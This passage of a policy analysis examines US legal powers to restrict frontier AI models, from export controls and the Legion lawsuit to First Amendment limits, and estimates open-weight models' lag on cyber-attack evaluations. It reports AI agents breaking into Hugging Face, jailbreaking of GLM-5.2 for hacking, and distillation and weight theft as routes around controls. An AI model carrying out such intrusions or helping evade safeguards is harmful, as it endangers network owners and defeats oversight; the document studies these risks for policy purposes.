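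The sponsors were mainly thinking of Chinese companies that rent advanced chips they are not allowed to buy. But the House wording would also cover a hosted model if the model counts as an item. Read literally, it would even cover the French engineer in San Francisco whenever the model ran on a server in another city.

The Senate version may be much narrower. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator McCormick's office, describes a bill about access to controlled technology through "cloud infrastructure". That term usually means rented computing power and storage, so a chatbot might fall outside it. According to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the definition is too narrow even for the bill's main purpose of controlling rented chips.

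Critics of the June order cite the House bill as evidence that Commerce lacked the power it used, since Congress would hardly need to grant it again. The argument is fair but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt, and McCormick's office claims only that ECRA "does not explicitly address" remote access. Commerce's own behaviour is better evidence. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute to control remote access.

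The Remote Access Security Act is not law. Latham & Watkins reported after the House vote that the bill was awaiting action by the Senate Banking Committee. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the committee's chairman agreed in early December to attach three export bills to the annual defence bill, but does not name the act among them. If it doesn't pass before the congressional term ends on 3 January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

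#### BIS acts without the statute

In November BIS restricted some remote access anyway, through its new rule on advanced chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies. The rule requires a licence once that service exceeds 12 million on BIS's scale of chip performance, equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the rule as further expanding export control to services that companies provide with controlled items.

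This rule can reach hosted models indirectly. Holland & Knight reports that BIS also counts computing power that a data centre supplies to a non-Chinese company if that company provides advanced models to Chinese firms. An American developer that served many Chinese customers from a data centre in Malaysia could therefore cause the data centre to need a licence. The rule would not apply if the developer served them from Virginia, because the chips there have not been exported.

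BIS has a stronger legal case here than it did in June, because the chips actually left the country and governments commonly attach conditions to how buyers use exported goods. According to WilmerHale, it is still unclear whether ECRA supports every part of the rule. BIS also maintains that an older rule has prohibited some of these rentals since 2023, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* points out that the older rule did not expressly mention renting computing power.

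### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, tried to get a court to decide the question by suing the federal government in Washington on 23 June 2026. Its complaint, quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), claimed a "contractual right and license to access and use Fable 5 model", on which Legion had built its platform. Legion asked the judge to set the order aside and, according to The Next Web (2026), signalled that it would also seek an injunction against enforcement.

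Legion mainly argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under ECRA, partly because using a hosted model is not a release. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", a category that includes books, films and news reports. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind most American sanctions, protects such materials. Section 4813(b) of ECRA generally bars Commerce from controlling items that IEEPA protects in this way, although Harvard Law Review treats the protection as a limit on sanctions that the export rules lack.

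That argument is still difficult to make, because the Treasury, which administers sanctions, has long held that the protection does not cover material that did not fully exist at the time of the transaction. Under that reading, the protection covers a finished film but not one that a foreign customer commissions. A model's answers look more like the commissioned film, since the model writes each one on request.

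The court never ruled, because Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued and Legion dropped the case once it had access again. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, argued afterwards in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that every company building on American AI remains exposed to the same kind of disruption. Her firm represented Legion, so the firm's criticism of the June settlement also comes from a participant in the dispute.

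The next company to sue may have trouble getting a ruling too. An order that lasts 18 days is likely to end before a judge reads the arguments. ECRA also exempts export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people usually use to challenge federal agencies. That leaves a customer like Legion to argue that the order violated the Constitution or that Commerce clearly exceeded the powers Congress gave it, and courts seldom accept the second argument.

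## May a government license or classify a private lab's work?

As written, the June order applied only to foreigners. It did not stop Anthropic from developing Fable 5 further, selling it to Americans or telling them how it worked. To control those activities, officials would have to classify the laboratory's work or require a licence to release a model in the United States. Classification mostly doesn't apply to work that the government neither paid for nor controls. Congress has not passed the statute that a domestic licence would need, and such a licence might conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

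### Why a laboratory's discovery is not secret by default

Executive Order 13526 covers only information that the US government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. If Anthropic's researchers use their own model on their own computers to find a weakness in a cipher, no official can classify the discovery under the order.

President Carter's 1978 order explicitly barred officials from classifying private research that drew on no classified information unless the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. President Reagan dropped that provision in 1982, but the general condition about ownership and control survived. Obama's order also forbids officials to classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security.

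If a laboratory reports a finding to the NSA, the agency can classify its own analysis of the finding because the government produced it. That classification binds the agency's staff and anyone who accepted secrecy rules in order to read the analysis. It does not cover the laboratory's earlier notes, so in principle the laboratory could publish its proof while the NSA's memo about the same proof remained top secret.

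#### Secret from creation

Nuclear weapons are the main exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act, data on their design, manufacture or use are secret from the moment they exist, whoever produced them and even if no official has seen them. Lawyers call such data "born secret". The act also covers data on producing nuclear material, and in 2001 the Energy Department used it to classify privately generated information about an Australian company's laser method for enriching uranium.

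The act probably already covers a bomb design produced by an AI model, since it applies regardless of where the data came from. To cover AI research in general, Congress would have to write a new definition. That would be difficult because "design of atomic weapons" describes a narrow subject, while the methods that make a model better at hacking also make it better at ordinary programming. Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, adds that a bomb-maker needs materials that are very hard to get as well as knowledge. AI developers face lower physical barriers, so control would depend more on secrecy, which would also be harder to enforce.

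#### Patents and contracts

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can issue a secrecy order if a defence agency finds that disclosing an invention would harm national security, even if the government has no stake in the invention. An order lasts up to a year, and officials can renew it. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received one after applying for a patent on a cipher device, but the government lifted it within months after a public outcry. Nobody can patent pure mathematics, and an AI laboratory can avoid a secrecy order by not applying for a patent. Many laboratories prefer to keep their methods as trade secrets anyway.

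Contracts and clearances are the most practical route. A company that does secret work for the Pentagon accepts the secrecy rules in its contract, and its cleared employees sign agreements that bind them for life. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's profits from a book he published without the agency's review, even though the government did not claim it contained classified information.

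The NSA reportedly wanted the laboratories to set up a small cryptography team. If the NSA hired that team, the team would produce its results for the government, and officials could classify them. The laboratories would first have to agree to this arrangement.

### The hydrogen bomb article

Only one court has directly decided whether the government can stop a private citizen from publishing a born secret. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland, who had no clearance, had pieced the design together from public sources, visits to weapons plants and interviews. The Energy Department obtained a draft, and the government sued.

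Eight years earlier, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren decided that the magazine's case was different because Morland had described a weapon, not past events, and because the Atomic Energy Act expressly allows the government to ask for an injunction. Warren issued the injunction in March, reasoning that a mistaken ruling for the magazine could lead to nuclear war, which would make the right to publish moot.

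Judge Warren's injunction against *The Progressive* lasted six months. In September 1979 the *Press Connection*, a Madison newspaper, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, with much the same information as the magazine's article. The government dropped the case and the magazine published the article. No appeals court ruled, so a judge in an AI case could follow Warren's decision or ignore it.

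Government lawyers in an AI case would lack what Warren mainly relied on, a statute that defines the secret and authorises the injunction. Mark doubts that speculative dangers would be enough, and wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated AI's destructive power. Officials now have more evidence to show a judge, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But that break-in was far less dangerous than a hydrogen bomb, and officials would still have to connect the danger to the particular document they wanted to suppress.

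### Cryptographers who sent their papers to the NSA

Around the same time, the NSA and academic cryptographers tried a voluntary arrangement. In 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, had written to warn an engineering society that presenting papers on codes at an international conference might break the arms-export rules. The letter alarmed researchers, and the agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, proposed talks.

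In 1981 a study group of academics recommended that authors send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, and authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group who had fought the order on his own patent application, dissented. Some researchers sent in their papers over the following years, and the NSA objected to few of them.

The scheme depended on goodwill, and a researcher who expected an objection could decline to take part. But its terms were public, unlike those of the NSA's reported request in 2026, and the author made the final decision.

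### Is a licence for software a licence for speech?

A law that requires permission to speak is a prior restraint even if officials nearly always grant it, because they can censor speech by refusing. Courts therefore examine licences for speech much more closely than other licences. An aircraft maker, for example, has no free-speech right to sell an uncertified aeroplane. Much depends on whether a model is more like a book or an aeroplane. The closest cases concern encryption software, which the US government treated as a munition until 1996.

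Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. To publish it online, he had to register as an arms dealer and get a licence, according to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before*. The State Department refused permission for both the source code and the paper explaining it, as Rozenshtein recounted in Lawfare in 2024. Bernstein sued, and a federal judge held in 1996 that both were speech.

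In 1999 an appeals panel in California also ruled for Bernstein. Two of its three judges objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules and the rehearing never finished. As a result, *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, which is famous for establishing that code is speech, never produced a final appellate ruling.

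*Junger v. Daley* is the appellate ruling that still stands. Peter Junger, who taught computer law in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed book chapter containing a program without a licence, but needed one to post the same program online. In 2000 the federal appeals court for the region held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges added that courts must consider what the code does when it runs.

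This second point has helped the government ever since. In 2001 another appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because Congress had targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

#### Weights

Weights are further from speech than Snuffle was, because nobody can read and discuss billions of numbers one by one. Rozenshtein argues that weights are instructions to a machine, not speech. Mark compares them to object code, but expects the First Amendment to protect the training programs that engineers write and read. An opposing essay in Lawfare treats a language model, trained on a huge collection of speech, as pure speech, and would require any restriction to pass the strictest constitutional test.

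The First Amendment protects a song even though nobody can read the data in the music file, so the fact that people can't read a model's weights can't be decisive. But weights seem closer to object code than to a music file, because a music file always plays the same song, which somebody composed, while weights can produce text that nobody has ever thought of.

#### Answers

A model's answers look more like speech. Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that they should be protected because Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and because a developer makes editorial choices when it selects training data and sets guardrails. The Supreme Court protected social media companies' editorial choices in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024).

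Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* challenges the second reason. If ChatGPT calls Paul the best Beatle, the user and everyone at OpenAI might disagree, so it is hard to see which human is expressing that opinion. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* finds several justices in *Moody* sceptical of treating an AI tool as an extension of its user's will. Their remarks are only a hint, because the case was not about the legal status of AI.

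Barthold's argument about readers is more convincing. In 1965 the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by mail, and its ruling did not depend on the foreign authors' rights. But a right to encounter ideas gives less support to someone who has lost access to one model and can ask another the same question.

### How good the government's reasons must be

Even if a model is speech, the government can restrict it for good enough reasons. If a rule depends on the subject or message of speech, the government must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Few laws pass this test, which is called strict scrutiny. A content-neutral rule need only serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

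A licensing test could check what a model does, such as whether it can break into a practice network. It could also check what the model writes on a particular subject, such as whether it will explain how to grow a dangerous virus, and Mark expects that courts may apply strict scrutiny to tests of this second kind.

The government has won even under demanding tests. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways to settle disputes, without requiring proof that they were about to attack. In January 2025 it upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Nation (2025) called that decision very good news for AI regulation. That may be too hopeful, because both cases involved a statute passed by Congress and a danger from foreign groups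 or governments. The government would find it harder to justify stopping an American laboratory from publishing its own model.

#### Safeguards for a licence

Congress need not wait for the courts to decide whether model weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections either way. This is prudent, because a court that later found weights to be speech could otherwise strike down the whole system.

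The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them. The Court held that the board had to decide within a short, fixed time. To ban a film, the board had to go to court itself and prove its case, and the court had to rule promptly. In other cases the justices have also required clear standards, so that an official cannot refuse a licence arbitrarily.

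Lutnick's June letter would have failed every part of this test. It contained no standard or deadline, and Anthropic had to apply for permission. The FRONTIER Act does better because it sets a 45-day limit and requires written reasons, but a developer would have to start the challenge. One option in Anthropic's proposal comes closest to passing, because emergency measures would lapse unless a court upheld them.

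Courts might not require the full *Freedman* procedure. In 2002 the Supreme Court let Chicago require permits for large gatherings in its parks without it, because the rules did not depend on what anyone planned to say. A licence based only on a model's measured hacking ability might be treated the same way, though it would still need clear standards.

### Which agency could do it?

Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a "narrow path" to regulating open-weight models. One obstacle is free speech, and another is that an agency has only the powers Congress gives it, and the court has become stricter about finding such powers in old or vague statutes.

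Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Congress had told the Environmental Protection Agency to base its emission limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction." The agency took this to include moving electricity generation from coal to wind and solar power, and the Supreme Court found the phrase too vague to support such a large change. By the same logic, a power over "emerging technologies" might be too vague to let Commerce decide which models American companies may sell.

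*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended *Chevron* deference, the forty-year-old rule that required courts to accept agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Judges may still find an agency's reading persuasive, especially if the agency has reasoned carefully and kept to the same view. BIS's three opinions on cloud computing would weaken its claim to consistency. But Congress can still explicitly leave a decision to an agency, and Commerce could argue that Congress did so when it let the department control technologies essential to national security.

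In February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under IEEPA, the sanctions law, showing that a claim of national emergency does not always save a broad reading of a statute. The justices disagreed about the reasons, and Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, considers the future of the major questions doctrine far from settled. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in 2025 that the doctrine does not apply to national security or foreign policy. If that view wins, export controls on AI will be easier for Commerce to defend than a domestic licence would be for another agency.

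#### Why Mark thinks Congress must act

Mark found no existing law under which an agency could approve the release of models, restrict open weights or classify AI research. NIST writes voluntary standards and cannot enforce them. The Food and Drug Administration can regulate AI in medical devices, and the Federal Aviation Administration can regulate it in aircraft, but neither has power over general-purpose models.

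President Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to demand information from AI developers. Congress wrote that act to secure supplies for national defence, for example by letting the government have its orders for scarce materials filled first. Model weights are not scarce, because anyone who has them can copy them, and restricting them is nearly the opposite of securing a supply.

A new agency would also need faster procedures than most agencies have. Under the ordinary process, the White House may take 90 days to review a draft rule, the public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second White House review may take another 90. These steps can take up to eight months, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. Mark therefore wants Congress to exempt AI licensing from parts of the process. He also advises Congress to define when a developer gains a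 legal right in its model, because the Constitution limits officials' power to take away such a right without a fair procedure.

The paper came from a mentored project, and its supervisors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, describe it as a starting point. Mark wrote it nine months before Commerce used export law against Anthropic. ECRA exempts Commerce from most of the slow procedures that worried him, so officials can do more without Congress than the paper suggests. The June order does not refute him, though, because it put no legal limits on domestic use and no court ruled on it.

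The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reached a similar conclusion a few weeks after the order. It urged the administration to create a public process immediately, but pointed out that only legislation would bind the next administration too.

### An order not to publish weights

Suppose an American company announces that it will post the weights of a model that can break into well-defended networks, and Commerce orders it not to. The EAR exclude software that anyone can freely obtain, and Harvard Law Review links this exclusion to the First Amendment's protection of access to information. But the weights are not yet public, so Commerce could call the upload itself an export of unpublished software.

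The company would have a good answer, because BIS wrote a specific rule when it wanted to keep control of gun-making files on the internet, and it has no such rule for model weights. Even the AI Diffusion Rule exempted open-weight models. A judge who wanted clear authority from Congress would have trouble finding it.

The government would do better on the free-speech argument. Officials could test the model and show the judge the results. They would object to what the weights do, and they could explain that nobody can recall the weights once they are released. The company could still publish a paper about its methods. If Congress passed a statute that set clear standards and provided for a quick hearing, such an order would probably survive. Under present law it might well fail, more because Commerce lacks the power than because weights are speech.

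### A request not to pursue a line of mathematics

An order to stop the cryptography research that reportedly worried the NSA in 2026 would have a much weaker legal basis. Mathematicians write proofs for other people to read, so a proof is much closer to Bernstein's paper than to a file of weights. No statute makes mathematics secret from the moment it is created, and the government did not own the laboratories' findings. A ban on only the computation that turns a known weakness into a working attack might be easier to defend, because running a computer is more conduct than speech. Officials would still need a law authorising that ban.

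Export law gives governments some control over a private lab's work. The Commerce Control List covers tools for breaking encryption and the technology to develop them. BIS exempts fundamental research only if the researchers intend to publish it, and OpenAI and Anthropic have decided not to publish their methods. They may therefore need a licence before some of their foreign employees can work on attacks on encryption. A lab can lose the exemption even if it withholds a finding for safety. However, export law could not stop the lab's American employees from continuing the work.

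A request avoids nearly all of these difficulties. The NSA needs no special power to ask for a pause, and if the company agrees, as with GPT-5.6, a court has nothing to review.

The White House had already used this method in the spring, when it refused to let Anthropic give more companies access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, and Anthropic complied. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, thezvi doubted that the White House had any legal authority over the decision, but thought it would have been unwise to test this. The GPT-5.6 delay may also have been closer to a licence than OpenAI's announcement suggested. SAN cites a report in *The Guardian* that the government was approving access "customer by customer", and adds that Lutnick personally pressed Altman to get other agencies' agreement first.

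A court can intervene when a government request is really a threat. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent booksellers' suppliers polite notices about objectionable books, and police followed up with visits. The Supreme Court treated this as censorship. In 2024 it unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association to sue a New York official who had allegedly pressed insurers to drop the group. The Cato Institute sees similar pressure, known as jawboning, in Emil Michael's remarks about using export controls on companies that do not cooperate. Those remarks would help a developer trying to prove a threat.

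But the developer would have to sue officials whose goodwill it needs for its next release. Its customers would find it harder to sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people who blamed government pressure for the removal of their social media posts lacked standing, because they had not shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were responsible.

Legion, the legal software company that sued over the June order, could point to a direct command. It stated in its complaint, quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, that Anthropic "took no independent action" and complied under threat of enforcement. A customer who had to wait for GPT-5.6 would have had a harder time claiming that, because OpenAI had agreed to the delay. An outside mathematician who wanted to read the cryptography findings would have an even weaker case, since the laboratories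 say they chose not to publish their methods.

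## How much time does withholding a model buy?

Even if the courts let the government withhold a model from foreigners indefinitely, the order protects people only until someone else has a comparable model, and only if defenders use the time to fix their systems. A four-month delay greatly helps a browser maker that can repair its product in a week, but does little for a hospital that won't replace its old machines for years.

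How long the protection lasts also depends on how many developers the government stops. If it stops one company's hosted model, attackers can switch to a rival's model once it is equally good, although the rival's safeguards will still hinder them. If it stops every American developer, the delay lasts until somebody abroad releases open weights of similar ability, which anyone can then run without safeguards. Most published measurements compare closed models with open-weight ones, and the most careful of these measurements concern hacking.

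### The July test of Kimi K3

Moonshot announced its open-weight model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, the British and American testing bodies published their results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

They used two main tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the programs in web pages. It measures how far the model gets towards turning each flaw into an attack. An early step is to reproduce a crash, and the last is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker hijack the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, whereas the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

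The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over, roughly 20 hours of work for a human expert. Kimi K3 had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two most reliable completed the attack in six and seven of their ten attempts.

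The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from those models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The network has no defenders and contains a route planted for the attacker, so completing the exercise shows only that a model can take over a small, weakly defended network once it is inside. The testers could run only some of their usual tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone.

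Ten attempts is also a small number. A model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15% of the time, while a model with a true rate of 60% would do that badly only about once in 600 such tests. The gap between Kimi K3 and the best closed models is therefore real, but its single success doesn't reliably distinguish it from a model that succeeded three times.

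### How many months behind?

In the summer of 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the gap in months. For a given open-weight model, AISI found the earlier closed model that performed about as well and compared their release dates. On 70 short hacking tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On simulated networks, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI's tests of open-weight models from most of 2025 had put the gap at six to ten months.

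AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has many of them and only a few networks, but a real intrusion resembles the networks more closely. The security company Irregular also found, in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, that GLM-5.2 often managed the early stages of an attack but failed to complete it. The model solved nothing in CyScenarioBench, the company's suite of long attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same month as GLM-5.2, succeeded 27% of the time on that suite, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

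Other researchers get different numbers because they measure different things. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight model trailed by six to seven months on cyber ability in October, and puts the average lag in general ability since January at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. The lag is probably shorter on public benchmarks because developers can train towards tests they can see, which would make open models look more capable than they are. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a historical range of 6 to 18 months.

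The trend in the gap is less clear than AISI's figures alone suggest. Epoch AI estimated the gap in general ability at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, so it grew slightly on that measure. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the cyber gap as "real but narrowing", which fits AISI's results, but a few models at each date are weak evidence of a trend.

### An estimate from one network

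The Last Ones allows a more direct estimate, because AISI has run both kinds of model on this 32-step network with the same token limit. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to complete the network, in three of ten attempts. According to Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026), the first open-weight model to do so was Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot released on 27 July. The gap between the announcement and the release was 111 days.

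Comparing how far models get on average gives a different answer. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Kimi K3 averaged 17. The closed model closest to Kimi K3 is Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, which averaged 16. That makes the gap five to six months.

| Measure on The Last Ones | Closed model | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First complete attack | Mythos Preview, 7 April | Kimi K3, 27 July | 111 days |
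| About 16 or 17 steps on average | Opus 4.6, February | Kimi K3, 27 July | 5 to 6 months |
| Six complete attacks in ten | A newer Mythos Preview, by July at the latest | No published result | Unknown |

The entry for six attacks in ten is the score of a newer version of Mythos Preview, reported in *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. No public test appears to show an open-weight model doing as well by early December, but the strongest open-weight models released since July seem to have no published score on this network, so one of them might be able to match it.

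Reliability matters most when a failed attempt could expose the attacker. If each attempt is independent, an attacker with a 10% chance of success needs 22 attempts to have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, while an attacker with a 60% chance needs three. If the target company never checks its logs, the extra attempts mostly just cost money, and each one is cheap. AISI put a full-length run at about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for the older closed models whose performance it matched. If the company has a good security team, each extra attempt is another chance to get caught. The date a model first succeeds is therefore the better warning date for poorly defended organisations, while the date it succeeds reliably is better for well-defended ones.

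These estimates assume that the government withholds every comparable closed model, but in June it withheld only Anthropic's. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already completed The Last Ones within weeks of Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it succeeded in two of ten attempts, while other accounts give one or three. By late July, four publicly released closed models had completed it. Withholding only Anthropic's models therefore delayed access to this level of ability by weeks at most, though any ability that only Mythos 5 had would have stayed unavailable for longer.

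The order lasted 18 days. If the government had instead kept every model as capable as Fable 5 off the market from 9 June, a lag of four to seven months would have ended between October 2026 and January 2027.

### Results since July

Open-weight models have improved since Kimi K3. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and released its weights in early November. The company removed hacking material from the training data because it did not want to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. On Moonshot's own cyber test, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, while a similar version without the precautions scored 90.5%. K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor.

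The small drop makes it seem less likely that developers can release strong coding models that are bad at hacking. AISI's explanation, reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, is that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. A developer can leave out the hacking examples, but a model that understands programs well will still find their flaws. Someone with the weights could also add the missing examples later.

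Closed models advanced further in the same months. On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had spent five months building. Unlike The Last Ones, the network was hardened and had no planted route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would break it. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it could finish, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

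The test conditions helped the models. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network, and one important Windows protection was disabled. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models access to internal systems from the start, though they had no passwords. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while a model one generation apart always succeeded.

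This makes a lag in months hard to interpret. A model six months behind can be nearly as good on one task and useless on another, depending on whether models have just improved at tasks of that difficulty. ExploitBench can no longer distinguish between the strongest models. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months.

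Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, used a lag of four to six months to predict that open-weight models will probably reach the level of the Astra models during 2027. That means between April and June if counted from 1 December, or slightly earlier if counted from OpenAI's release of the models. The prediction depends on open-weight developers matching a large jump as quickly as they have matched smaller ones. AISI warned in the summer that its measurements couldn't establish that they can. Kimi K3's one complete attack shows that open-weight developers partly matched the jump made by Mythos Preview.

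### Enough time for what?

A delay of four to six months is long enough to find and repair many software flaws. But it can be nearly useless against threats to encryption, because replacing the encryption in banks and government systems takes far longer.

Fixes also create a new danger until people install them. Firefox is an open-source browser, so its developers publish a fix in the program's code before they send the update to users. Anyone who compares the old code with the new can work out what was wrong. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. Anthropic had found earlier that its restricted model, Mythos Preview, could build 8 working attacks from 18 Firefox fixes. The tests differ, so the scores aren't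 comparable, but anyone could now download a model with an ability that had worried people in Mythos Preview.

A defender who uses the delay to find flaws but is slow to install the fixes may therefore end up worse off. Haigh advises organisations to install fixes within hours and to take systems offline if they can't repair or monitor them. Many organisations cannot work that fast, and a longer delay would help them only if they spent it replacing those systems.

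Attackers act quickly when a new model is released. GLM-5.2 came out in mid-June, and by 25 June people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak it for hacking, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

### Four ways round a control

*Independent development* is the most important way for others to catch up, and controls on finished American models don't affect it. Anthropic and OpenAI reached the same level on The Last Ones in the same month without each other's weights. Chinese developers also have long experience. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* traces Z.ai's models back to 2021 and describes the company's skill as the simplest explanation for its results.

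*Theft of the weights* would eliminate the gap. The thief gets the withheld model itself, without safeguards, and needs only the computers to run it. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes and fits on one ordinary hard drive. The weights are on a server whether or not the model is released, so only good security protects them from thieves. A government that withholds a model without checking the developer's security may gain much less time than it thinks.

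*Distillation*, training one model on another's answers, is the route a cut-off affects most directly, because it requires access to the running model. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that Moonshot distilled Fable to build Kimi K3. Fable 5 was publicly available for only about 18 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3. The June order had roughly halved the time in which Moonshot could have copied Fable 5, but it did not prevent Kimi K3's release. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why the model did so badly on ExploitBench. This is plausible because a model that refuses to write attacks provides few examples of them to train on.

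Open releases abroad let foreign companies and governments decide when the delay ends. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners examined the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Moonshot filtered its training data, and China's draft export rules could slow later releases. If Chinese companies or officials become more cautious, an American restriction will delay access for longer, even if American policy stays the same. Washington's own testing scheme reportedly left out open-weight models, at least at first, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

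### Where export law can still act

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce these risks, but only if they apply before a model is published or after it is downloaded. A control on the download page would achieve nothing for a model such as Kimi K3, because its developer is Chinese and copies are already widespread.

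Before publishing a model, a foreign developer needs advanced chips to train it and may want access to American models to distil. Export law covers the chips well but hosted access much less clearly, though American developers can block suspicious bulk use without a government order. The government could also order an American developer not to publish its model's weights, but a company that wants to publish them would contest the order.

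After a model is published, users still need computing power to run it. A criminal group would probably rent the dozens of specialised chips that Kimi K3 needs. BIS's November rule on remote computing covers large-scale use by Chinese companies, not small rentals by criminals. A cloud company could notice such a customer if it checked, but smaller models need fewer chips, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on consumer hardware catch up with the frontier within a year. The need for computing power therefore adds some delay but provides little lasting control.

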